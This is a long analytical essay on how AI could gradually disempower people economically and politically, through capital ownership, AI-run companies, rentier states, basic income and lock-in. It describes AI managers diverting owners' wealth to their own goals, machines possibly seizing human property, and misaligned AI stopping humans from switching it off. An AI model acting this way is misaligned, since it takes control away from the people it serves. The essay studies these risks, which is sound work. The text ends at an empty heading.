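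Some evidence for this comes from how people value things. Households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is much larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others could not have it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made art print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. However, a preference for unique prints is quite different from a preference for human nurses, and patients may feel differently if a machine turns out to be better at nursing.

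Philip Trammell, commenting on the essay, made a stronger objection. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people then. If wealth alone pushed spending towards human work, performers should by now receive a large share of spending. They receive almost none, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would probably speed up invention, so what billionaires buy today may be a poor guide to what ordinary people would buy if they became as rich.

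Imas claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will hold steady, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Horses are a possible precedent. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses has never come close to zero, although horses now do a far smaller share of the work.

The number of jobs in the relational sector also depends on how much money its customers have. An automated mining company won't pay extra for a service because a person provides it. In the 20-year example, if people spent half their money on services from other people, they would spend about 86 units. That is nearly as much as people spent on everything at the start, but it would be only 14 per cent of the economy. Workers such as baristas might be very well paid, as long as enough of their customers had an income from outside the relational sector.

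## Whether owning the machines keeps people in charge

A pensioner who lives on dividends does no work, but cafés still sell her coffee and the companies she invests in still owe her a share of their profits. If machines did all the work, everyone might live like this. People would own machines that did what they asked, and the profits would pay for whatever they wanted. Companies would still have to please their customers, so the economy would serve people even if they did no work.

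Human ownership of the machines is the best reason to think that full automation need not end human control. Even after automation breakaway, when further automation no longer needs workers' savings, all the owners could be human. But ownership keeps people in control only if their property stays secure, owners can tell what their machines are doing, and enough people own something.

### Whether machines would respect human property

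Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even machines far more powerful than people might have a reason to leave human property alone. Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, which the other 49 American states could take by changing the constitution or by force. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because people would no longer feel that their property was safe and would stop investing. The Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921, and the economy collapsed, although a civil war was also going on.

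Machines that traded with one another would face the same problem. If some of them robbed humanity, each would have to consider that it might be next. But a machine has this reason for restraint only if it has something to lose, so Assadi wants AI systems to own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want to let AI systems hold property and make contracts. They use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would greatly harm both sides.

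Assadi accepts that the argument fails in some cases. A single system that overtook the whole world within days would have no trading partners to frighten, but Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Machines that could coordinate almost perfectly might agree to rob only people, but Assadi expects coordination to remain difficult because neural networks can't easily prove to one another what they will do. The worst precedent in the essay is Tasmania, where 19th-century settlers met people with far simpler technology and no shared legal system, killed many of them and removed the rest.

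Commenters on *On owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what would happen even if AI remained obedient. One argued that AI trained to serve its users and respect the law would probably preserve money and ownership, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. Another answered that newly powerful groups often use technological upheaval to push out the old elite.

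If Assadi is right, property rights for machines might protect people from absolute disempowerment while making relative disempowerment more likely. Machines with property can save and invest, so their share of the economy can grow even if they respect everything people already own.

### An investor whose AI manages a fund

An owner usually knows less about a business than the person who runs it, and the two may want different things. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The owner, or principal, can't fully check the manager, or agent, because checking every decision would take as much time and knowledge as making it.

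Suppose Ruth puts $100,000 into a fund. An AI chooses which companies the fund buys, and other AI systems run those companies. After 20 years at 8 per cent a year, she has about $466,000 and is pleased. But the companies could have earned her 12 per cent a year, leaving her with about $965,000. They spent the difference on expansion she never asked for. She can't see what the fund could have earned, and comparing it with rival funds won't help if they own the same companies.

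Shareholders already deal with this problem by auditing accounts and punishing managers who cheat. A manager who cares only about money will stay honest if

$$p \times F > g$$

where $g$ is the gain from cheating, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the penalty. If cheating brings in $1 million and auditors catch one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. If the business becomes so complicated that they catch only one in a hundred, it has to exceed $100 million. Human managers can also go to prison, but an AI that owns nothing may have little to lose.

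In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) expects the problem to become much worse when managers are smarter and faster than investors and work in industries that investors don't understand. People could then lose practical control of companies well before they lose ownership.

When Millidge later reposted *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on LessWrong, one reply was that good enough alignment would remove the problem. If people's AI systems were fully devoted to them, owners would have expert investors, managers and auditors on their side. Ruth's own AI could read every account and tell her that the companies were expanding at her expense.

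This is a good reply, but it relies on the same assumption as Christiano's objection to the production web, that researchers can build machines that keep serving their owners when nobody is checking. It also requires owners to have wishes and state them. If Ruth only ever asks for the best return, a fund that does exactly what she asks may reinvest nearly everything without anyone having chosen what the investment is for.

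### The landowners and the factories

Millidge compares today's owners of capital with the aristocrats who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had the money to build factories and controlled the government. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they lost most of their relative power, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

One reason was that their wealth was in farmland, while most of the growth came from mills, mines and railways. Investors today can try to avoid this mistake by buying a little of everything. But stock market indexes mostly cover companies that are already large, and no fund can buy a piece of every start-up. A new company in a fast-growing industry may also need so little outside money that its founders keep most of the shares.

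Landowners also had trouble working out what to charge. A landlord knew what a wheat field would earn and could set the rent to take nearly all the profit, but he had no idea what a cotton mill would earn on the same land. Suppose he raises the rent from £100 to £200 and thinks he has made an excellent deal, but the mill makes £1,000 before rent. The mill owner keeps £800 and builds another mill. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital in the same way, because the people who finance them won't know how much they could demand in return.

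Even a small leak would add up. If a fraction $\lambda$ of people's wealth passes to machines in each "economic generation" and none of it comes back, then after $n$ generations people own a share of

$$(1-\lambda)^n$$

With a leak of 1 per cent, people still own 90 per cent after ten generations and 61 per cent after 50. With a leak of 10 per cent, they own 35 per cent after ten and about half of 1 per cent after 50. Millidge thinks newcomers in real economies probably get more than half of the new value, and that faster growth makes each generation shorter.

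But some of the wealth could come back. If taxes return a fraction $\tau$ of the machines' wealth to people in each generation, the human share stops falling when it reaches

$$\frac{\tau}{\lambda+\tau}$$

With a leak of 10 per cent and a tax of 5 per cent, the human share ends up at a third. So Millidge's argument shows only that ownership alone won't preserve that share, not that it must shrink to nothing.

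Some readers on LessWrong disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families that lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. Millidge agrees that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, and thinks nearly everyone might become much richer in an automated economy while losing control of it.

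A bigger problem with the comparison is that the industrialists were also human. When wealth passed from landowners to mill owners, power moved from one group of people to another. Wealth could pass to machines only if they were able to keep it, legally or in practice.

### Control by a few people and control by nobody

If only a few people owned the machines, most people still wouldn't be in charge. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the fear of machines escaping human control has distracted people from asking "who controls those who control the AI". The paper explores a disaster that Carvalho considers unlikely, in which AI companies absorb much of the world economy and become part of the security services of the United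 States and China.

Suppose a hundred people own every company. If they decide to build hospitals instead of data centres, and the machines build the hospitals, then people still direct the economy, although nearly everyone has lost any say in it. If the machines keep building data centres, nobody is in charge. The same is true if the owners stopped making such decisions years ago and no longer know how to.

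These outcomes need different remedies. Competition law or a tax on large fortunes could weaken the hundred owners, but neither would fix machines that disobeyed them. Better alignment would make the machines obey, but that would give the hundred owners more power. Spreading ownership more widely could even make companies harder to supervise. Someone with $1,000 in a company loses $10 if its managers waste 1 per cent of its value, so she won't spend $100 on checking. An owner with $1 billion would lose $10 million and could easily afford a team of auditors.

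Full automation could also freeze today's inequality, according to an argument summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Nobody could get rich by working or starting a company. Everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser and earn the same return, so each person's share of total wealth would stay about the same.

Equally good investment advice would not help people who couldn't buy the best investments. When Trammell wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Americans could not invest directly in the AI company xAI through an ordinary pension account, but the sultan of Oman could. If two investors start with equal fortunes, and one earns 15 per cent a year while the other earns 10 per cent, the first will be nearly four times as rich after 30 years. Trammell concludes that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially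 the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous or some upheaval resets their fortunes.

### Companies that AI could run in law

A company is a legal person and can own property. If the law let an AI system run a company, the system could therefore control assets without owning anything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for this purpose, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which would be run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people.

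Their main aim is to establish who is responsible when an AI causes harm, which is hard when AI systems can copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear. The owner of an A-corp would give its managing AI a secret digital key. That AI could then issue limited permissions to other systems, such as making purchases of up to $100. A bank or a supplier would check the permission without knowing which copy of which model held it. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as the company's own act.

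An A-corp could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. Since AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect them to protect the company's assets by avoiding fines and lawsuits. The AI would then have something to lose, which Ruth's fund manager may not have had.

The arrangement could also let machines start spending money on their own goals. If an AI manager wanted something its human owner didn't, the owner could take all the money out and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a successful company might rationally prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. The sort of leak that Millidge describes would then occur even though a human owned the company.

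Limited liability is another difficulty, because a company's owners normally lose only what they put into it. A company with $1 million can pay for $500,000 of damage. If its owner splits it into 100 AI-run companies with $10,000 each, the victims of any one may collect only $10,000. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reports Claudio Zucca's argument that such splitting would be easy because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Many of them would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

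American states are moving in opposite directions on whether AI may run companies. Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, requires the directors of ordinary corporations to be human. But a draft bill there would create "Artificial Intelligence Companies", with AI agents as their legally recognised managers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November 2026. The companies would operate as a test under state supervision, but many of the records they gave regulators would be exempt from public disclosure.

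Under the plan described in *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), each company would have a single member, either a person or another company. The company could buy and sell property, take on obligations and go to court at the AI agent's direction. The official who would run the programme set out the plan with the chief executive of Norm Ai, an AI firm. Arbel and colleagues' requirement for identifiable human owners seems safer, because it can be hard to find any person at the end of a chain of companies that own one another.

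Other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's was signed in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Hoel and Aguirre support this approach in *The Rights Monster* (2026), arguing that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous.

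Banning legal personhood for AI may not stop it from running companies, because the company can be the legal person while the AI makes its decisions. Tennessee law recognises organisations whose members govern them through software. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company officers or directors. Even that might not help much if a human director approved whatever the AI proposed.

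Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. They think that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and taxes might discourage AI less than they discourage people, since an AI may not care about leisure. People could still vote to keep AI out of critical industries, or to limit the size of each A-corp until it had proved trustworthy.

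The comparison is fair, since companies will probably hand decisions to AI whether or not the law recognises it, and a public register would at least show who owned what. But the answer relies on voters keeping their power after the economy no longer needs their work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues cite the rentier state as a precedent, because it gets more of its income from oil or similar sources than from taxes. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. If AI did all the work and the fighting, governments could become rich and powerful without their citizens.

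*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Most people there lack a say in how their country is run. Their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

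Political scientists disagree about the extent to which oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But the Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they found oil, and some countries may depend on oil because bad government has held back the rest of their economy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

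If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. Oil money often goes straight to the government, but AI profits might go first to private shareholders. A government that had to tax those shareholders would need their cooperation, so it would have a reason to listen to them, but not to everyone else. That would lead towards rule by a few owners.

### Paying people who no longer earn wages

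Governments could replace lost wages with a basic income, and an automated economy might easily afford one. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that once American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, giving 1 per cent of it to people in other countries would be enough to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year.

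Making the payments last would be harder. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once production and military power no longer depended on the population. Duvenaud expects the recipients to quarrel over the money. Today, one person can usually create wealth without taking it from others, but if everyone lived on a fixed sum, each group could gain only at another's expense. He acknowledges that people might instead unite to demand a larger sum, and that humanity might keep a small income from the machines forever.

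People's influence also depends on how the government sets their basic income. Suppose basic income starts at 20 per cent of all spending, then rises only with consumer prices while the economy grows tenfold. It would fall to 2 per cent of spending. People could still buy the same things, except those like land, whose price the other 98 per cent of spending might push out of reach. A payment fixed as a share of total income would preserve much more of their influence.

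Shared ownership of capital could offer votes as well as money, whether people held shares individually or through a public fund. But people would need the profits to live on, and owners who spend their profits fall behind owners who reinvest them. Suppose a public fund starts with 20 per cent of all capital, everyone earns 10 per cent a year, and the other owners reinvest everything:

| What the public fund pays out | Its share of capital after 20 years |
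|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Half its profits | 9% |
| All its profits | 4% |

Real owners spend some of their profits too, so the fund would probably fall more slowly than this. But an automated company run only to grow would not need to spend any of its profits on a household.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a shared fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court later upheld the decision. Voters could still respond, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. Individually owned shares would be harder for a government to cut, but people could sell them. In 1992 Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became highly concentrated.

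Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the sale of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies often charge by the token. If the tax were 10 per cent, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The businesses that supply the computing power would check the number of tokens, and could fall back on a standard estimate or an inspection of the model. Countries would collect the tax where people used the AI, so even countries without AI companies would receive some revenue. Irwin and colleagues leave the problem of models that people run on their own computers to further research.

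The tax would apply only to final consumption, so businesses would pay nothing on the AI they used to make or sell other things. This avoids discouraging investment, but it also exempts the activity most likely to escape human direction. In the earlier 20-year example, human-directed spending grew from 95 units out of 100 to 172 out of about 606. If people always spent half their money on AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise nearly 5 per cent of total spending at the start but only 1.4 per cent at the end. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with machines. But a company that replaced a clerk with software would apparently owe no token tax, because it would be using the software for business.

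Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for a period when people have lost much of their income from work but still do most of the consuming. It could be useful then, especially for countries that import their AI. If machines also did much of the buying, governments would need to tax capital or the machines' own spending.

### What money can't direct

If basic income, shared capital or taxes on AI kept people buying things, their purchases could still steer the production of consumer goods. But much of an automated economy might not produce consumer goods.

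Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units a year. People receive 200 as a basic income, and automated companies reinvest the other 800. If people switch from coffee to tea, growers respond as they do today. But if people would rather have slower growth and more forests, they can't bring that about by changing what they buy, because their purchases don't pay for the 800 units the companies reinvest. They would need power over the companies as shareholders or voters, and enough information to use it.

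A comfortable population with plenty of free time might be well placed to demand that power, but Duvenaud fears that this would alarm governments. He thinks a state could not survive today's freedom to protest if 30 or 40 per cent of people had little else to do, so it would restrict that freedom. Pensioners are some evidence against this, since they have free time, live largely on money that others produce, and vote in such large numbers that politicians compete to please them. But workers have reasons to keep supporting pensioners, because they love their parents and expect to retire themselves, and neither reason would apply to machines.

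## Why the process could be hard to reverse

Suppose a country lets automated companies reinvest most of what the country produces, and 20 years later its people decide they would rather have slower growth and more forests. The loss of control would have been a long and expensive mistake even if they could still make that change, and far worse if they couldn't.

Lock-in, where a state of affairs has become very costly or impossible to reverse, comes in three grades:

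| Grade | Who could reverse it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | One company or country, at a heavy price | A hospital drops its scheduling software and spends two years hiring and training human schedulers |
| Collective | Only many companies or countries acting together | A country bans automated management, and its exporters lose their customers to automated rivals abroad |
| Permanent | Nobody, at any price | People no longer have any realistic way to regain influence over the economy |

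Lock-in that is hard to undo is common, but that is little evidence of whether it could become permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), lock-in would be permanent only if people lost both their influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing them decisions is not enough, because people delegate constantly and can usually change the rules afterwards. A country that has failed to regain control after 50 years might still succeed in the 51st, so anyone who predicts permanence has to explain what would continue to block every way of regaining control.

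### How a small lead can settle the matter

The economist Brian Arthur developed the best-known theory of how markets get locked in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If slightly more of them happen to drive on the left, the left becomes safer, so more drivers choose it until everyone does, even if it isn't the better side. Paying a few drivers to move to the right would then be useless or harmful.

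In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time, choose once and never switch. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. A customer who naturally leans towards A gets

$$a + r\,n_A \ \text{ from A} \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + r\,n_B \ \text{ from B}$$

where $a$ is larger than $b$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier customers, and $r$ is what each of them adds. She will choose B anyway if its lead is large enough:

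$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}$$

If $a = 10$, $b = 5$ and $r = 2$, and half the customers lean towards A while the other half lean equally strongly towards B, then a lead of three customers is enough to win over everybody. Customers arrive in random order, so the lead rises and falls at random. It takes nine customers on average for one technology to get three ahead, and everyone after that chooses it.

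The cost of undoing this rises quickly. When B has just moved three ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next customer who leans towards A to choose A. After 20 more customers have chosen B, the subsidy would have to exceed 41. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people have a reason to join the side they expect to win.

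### Which parts of automation fit the model

Path dependence applies best to dealings between companies. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Likewise, software that negotiates and pays by itself is more useful to a company whose suppliers have compatible software, which would give companies a reason to stay in Critch's production web. AI systems may also improve as their makers learn from more customers' complaints.

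Other parts of Arthur's model fit automation badly. Arthur notes that hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because suitable dam sites run short. Data centres need electricity, chips and land, and if these become scarce, each company that automates makes automation more expensive for the next. Machines and people might then share the work. A robot that carries boxes around a warehouse is also worth about the same to its owner whether or not anyone else has one. And real companies, unlike Arthur's customers, can choose again when their equipment wears out.

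Some economists doubt that markets often get stuck with an option that people know to be worse. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis examine an example of Arthur's in which the first customer gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B. Everyone chooses A, although B would be better if more than 30 people used it. They reply that B's owner could pay early customers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. If 100 customers were expected, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on these payments, and A's owner only 1,450.

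Video recorders are a popular example of lock-in, but the early leader lost. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS then overtook it within months, largely because VHS could record for longer.

This answer works well for video recorders but less well for human control of the economy, because nobody owns that control. A company that keeps its human managers pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of living in an economy that people can control. No investor can buy that benefit cheaply and sell it later at a profit.

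### Systems that nobody can safely switch off

In a December 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had given to AI. They might have no other way to do it as efficiently, and the AI systems might be able to stop them, since by then AI would probably be running most of the armed forces that mattered. The second reason requires a failure of alignment, but the first would apply even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

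Suppose a city relies on automated companies to deliver its food and no longer has another delivery system ready. Homes and shops hold enough food for five days, and people would need 30 days to organise deliveries without the companies' software. The mayor can switch the software off, but doing so would leave the city without food for 25 days.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no replacement. Switching the system off may also stop only part of the process, because other companies may be running copies of the software, and people or machines may already have acted on its decisions. Circuit breakers, which pause trading on stock exchanges, avoid most of these problems because a five-minute pause does little harm.

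The city could get out of this position by leaving the software running while it built larger food stores and trained a reserve fleet, then switching over when they were ready. The reserve would have to be independent of the software, since drivers who relied on it for their routes would be no help. The reserve would also cost money every year without earning any, so a company that paid for one voluntarily would be at a disadvantage.

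### Skills that people stop learning

Dependence on AI lasts longer if people forget how to do the work. Suppose 1,000 people in a country know how to run a power grid by hand, 5 per cent of those remaining retire each year, and nobody trains replacements. After 20 years, 358 are left. If each of them could then train one newcomer every five years, and the newcomers could do the same, the country would have 1,000 again in about seven and a half years, ignoring retirements. If training began only after 60 years, 46 people would be left, and rebuilding would take about 22 years.

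The real delay could be longer, because the grid would have changed. Someone who learned from a 2026 manual might not be able to run equipment that machines had since redesigned several times. But AI could teach the skills, perhaps much faster than 46 elderly engineers could.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments could lose the ability to govern in a similar way. In the paper's model, their capacity to challenge AI's recommendations changes each year according to

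$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, $u_t$ is 1 if the human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ and $\alpha$ set how fast it fades. As capacity falls, officials delegate more, which reduces it further.

That feedback is plausible, but the model can't show that the loss is irreversible, because its equation has no term for training and so capacity can never rise. Sahoo's forecast that recovery becomes infeasible within 15 to 20 years is also unreliable, partly because one of the sources for how fast skills fade is a psychology article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". So far the loss of skills has been argued for more than observed, and Armstrong and Shah found few clear signs of it in the companies they studied.

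### Rivals who gain if one country slows down

A country that had built reserves and retrained its people could still hesitate to rely on them for fear of falling behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a scenario in which corporate boards try to overrule their AI's strategy and their share prices plummet because the AI's strategy was better. A government would face the same problem on a larger scale if its exporters lost customers and its army fell behind.

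Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that restricting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development. A pause has to bind only the few organisations that can build the most advanced systems, while limits on use would have to bind every company, government and person with something to gain from using AI.

This is collective lock-in, and countries have escaped similar situations before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members also discouraged countries from staying outside the agreement by restricting trade in those chemicals with them. But only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and industry soon had substitutes. A government that fears its neighbours may not see human managers and soldiers as an adequate substitute for AI.

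### Companies that defend their position

Companies that profit from automation have a reason to oppose attempts to reverse it. Suppose a rule earns each of ten companies $200 million a year and costs each of 100 million households $20. Every company can afford a team of lobbyists, but few households would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $20. Automated companies might increase this advantage by using AI to respond to every proposed regulation within minutes, though consumer groups could use the same tools. A government that relied on taxes from AI would also lose revenue by siding with the households.

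Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and delayed restrictions for a long time. Yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to little more than 10 per cent. Researchers could show the harm of smoking by counting deaths from lung cancer, but people who have lost influence over an economy may have no comparable measure of what they have lost.

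### Benefits people can see and losses they can't

Shoppers notice when a fridge gets cheaper, but they can't see what the economy would have produced if they'd had more say in it. A politician who wanted to restrict automation would have to ask voters to accept higher prices now in return for protection against something that might never happen.

Sahoo adds that visible emergencies crowd out work on slower dangers. If a wave of bankruptcies puts people out of work, officials move money and analysts into relief. The office studying long-term risks loses its best people and struggles to get them back, because nobody sees the disasters it prevents. The government is then less prepared for the next emergency.

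Christiano also describes a quiet failure. He compares humanity to someone who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing ever happens, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. In the futures where people lose control, he expects that they mostly won't push back very hard, though he thinks violent conflict could result if they did.

He also worries that people's values could change along the way. A society on a bad path might be content with it because it would judge the path by its new values. Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy theorist, who ends up enjoying what he once disliked, presents the same difficulty, but here nobody would remain outside to notice the change.

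### Goals that could last for millions of years

None of these obstacles is obviously permanent. But in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to preserve its goals in detail and pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

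Human institutions change because their leaders die, their successors want different things, and rebels or invaders sometimes overthrow them. AI staff need not age, and engineers can store exact copies of them. If the meaning of a goal later became unclear, a newer system could check it against a copy of the original system.

Copies also protect against errors. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its goals, each with a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. If the copies are damaged independently, most will be wrong at the same time about once in two billion years. This calculation does not hold if a single flaw can affect all 11, which is a danger when every copy runs on the same software.

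The argument depends on three demanding conditions. Someone must know how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it. The institution must be strong enough to resist every rival and rebellion, which would probably require the support of most of the world's economic and military powers. And there must be no outside force, such as an alien civilisation, strong enough to disrupt it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they don't predict that anyone will build one.

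Even sympathetic writers have found long-term lock-in hard to argue for. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls it one of the weakest points in the case that this century could shape the very distant future. He describes his earlier treatment, which linked to informal notes by Riedel, as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but nobody can test claims about the next million years.

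An economy of competing automated companies has no dominant institution to lock it in place, and competition keeps changing what the companies do. People might still stay excluded while everything else about the economy changed. But permanent lock-in is easier to explain if people lose power first and the companies or governments that come out on top then build a lasting institution to protect their position. People could also use the same methods in advance to make their right to overrule machines very hard to remove.

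### Would people notice and act?

People have undone many arrangements that looked fixed. Sweden, unlike Arthur's island, had a government that could set a date for everyone to change sides, and on 3 September 1967 the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, although slave owners were rich and some sat in Parliament.

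80,000 Hours takes gradual disempowerment seriously but is very uncertain about how likely it is, and lists several reasons somemight not consider it a pressing problem. If people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems may help them deal with this one. Disempowerment may also stop well short of an existential catastrophe unless AI is scheming against people. Some futures without human control might be good, with people flourishing under benevolent machines. Finally, there may be no good solutions, which would be a reason to work on something else but wouldn't make a good outcome more likely.

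The most important of these objections is that AI could help people reverse the process. A slow process gives people years to notice it, and honest AI advisers could explain where it was heading, as Shulman argued about the production web. AI could also help governments negotiate an agreement and check that others were keeping to it. But the companies and governments that benefited from the existing arrangement would have capable advisers too, and could probably afford more of them.

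Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason for caution about historical precedents, which is that even the worst past systems relied on people. This reliance left those people some influence and meant that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. British slavery fits this account fairly well. The plantations could not run without enslaved people, whose large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped bring about abolition.

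Sweden's switch to driving on the right and the ozone treaty are harder to explain this way, because neither required strikes or rebellion. Governments acted on expert advice and, in Sweden's case, against the result of an earlier referendum. But those governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and nobody knows how they would have acted if they had not needed them.

### When one loss feeds another

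Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the loss of control and coordinate to stop it, mainly because pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing them could outspend them. If AI also gives the state more influence over what people believe, they may find it harder to organise against either the companies or the state.

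Attempts to repair one loss can create another. For example, a basic income would support people who lost their wages but leave them dependent on the government that paid it. Strict controls on AI-made news might protect public debate from manipulation but would give officials more power over what people could read.

Even so, losses that spread need not keep growing. Let $x$ be the human influence that people have lost over the economy and $y$ what they have lost over the state. Each year, people repair a fraction $h$ of each loss, and a fraction $a$ of each loss spreads to the other system:

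$$x_{t+1} = (1-h)\,x_t + a\,y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-h)\,y_t + a\,x_t$$

Suppose both losses start at 10 points and 10 per cent of each spreads every year. If people repair 15 per cent of each loss a year, both shrink to 3.6 points after 20 years. If they repair only 5 per cent, both grow to about 27 points.

If culture is included as a third system, with the same starting loss and the same rate of spread to and from each of the others, each system receives damage from the other two. Repairing 15 per cent a year is then no longer enough, and all three losses grow by 5 per cent a year.

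Much of the disagreement is about whether people would repair the damage faster than it spread. Those who expect people to react think repair would speed up as the harm became obvious and AI tools improved. Kulveit and colleagues think repair would slow down, because automation would remove strikes, wages and other sources of the influence people use to make repairs. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or the rate of repair, and both could change a great deal as AI improves.

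The time available for repairs is just as uncertain. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that gradual disempowerment could happen over perhaps five to ten years, which would leave little time to retrain the grid operators. Mowshowitz thinks people could pass a point of no return even sooner, long before any physical catastrophe, but describes that point as at least partly a matter of degree. If so, people may never get a clear final warning, though for much of the process they could still recover some of what they had lost.

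## Ways to keep economic activity under human direction

People may never get a clear final warning that they are losing control of the economy, so they need ways to measure and keep their influence over it. Basic income, shared capital and token taxes could leave them with money to spend, but other measures would have to ensure that companies and their software still responded to how they spent it.

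### Measuring human influence

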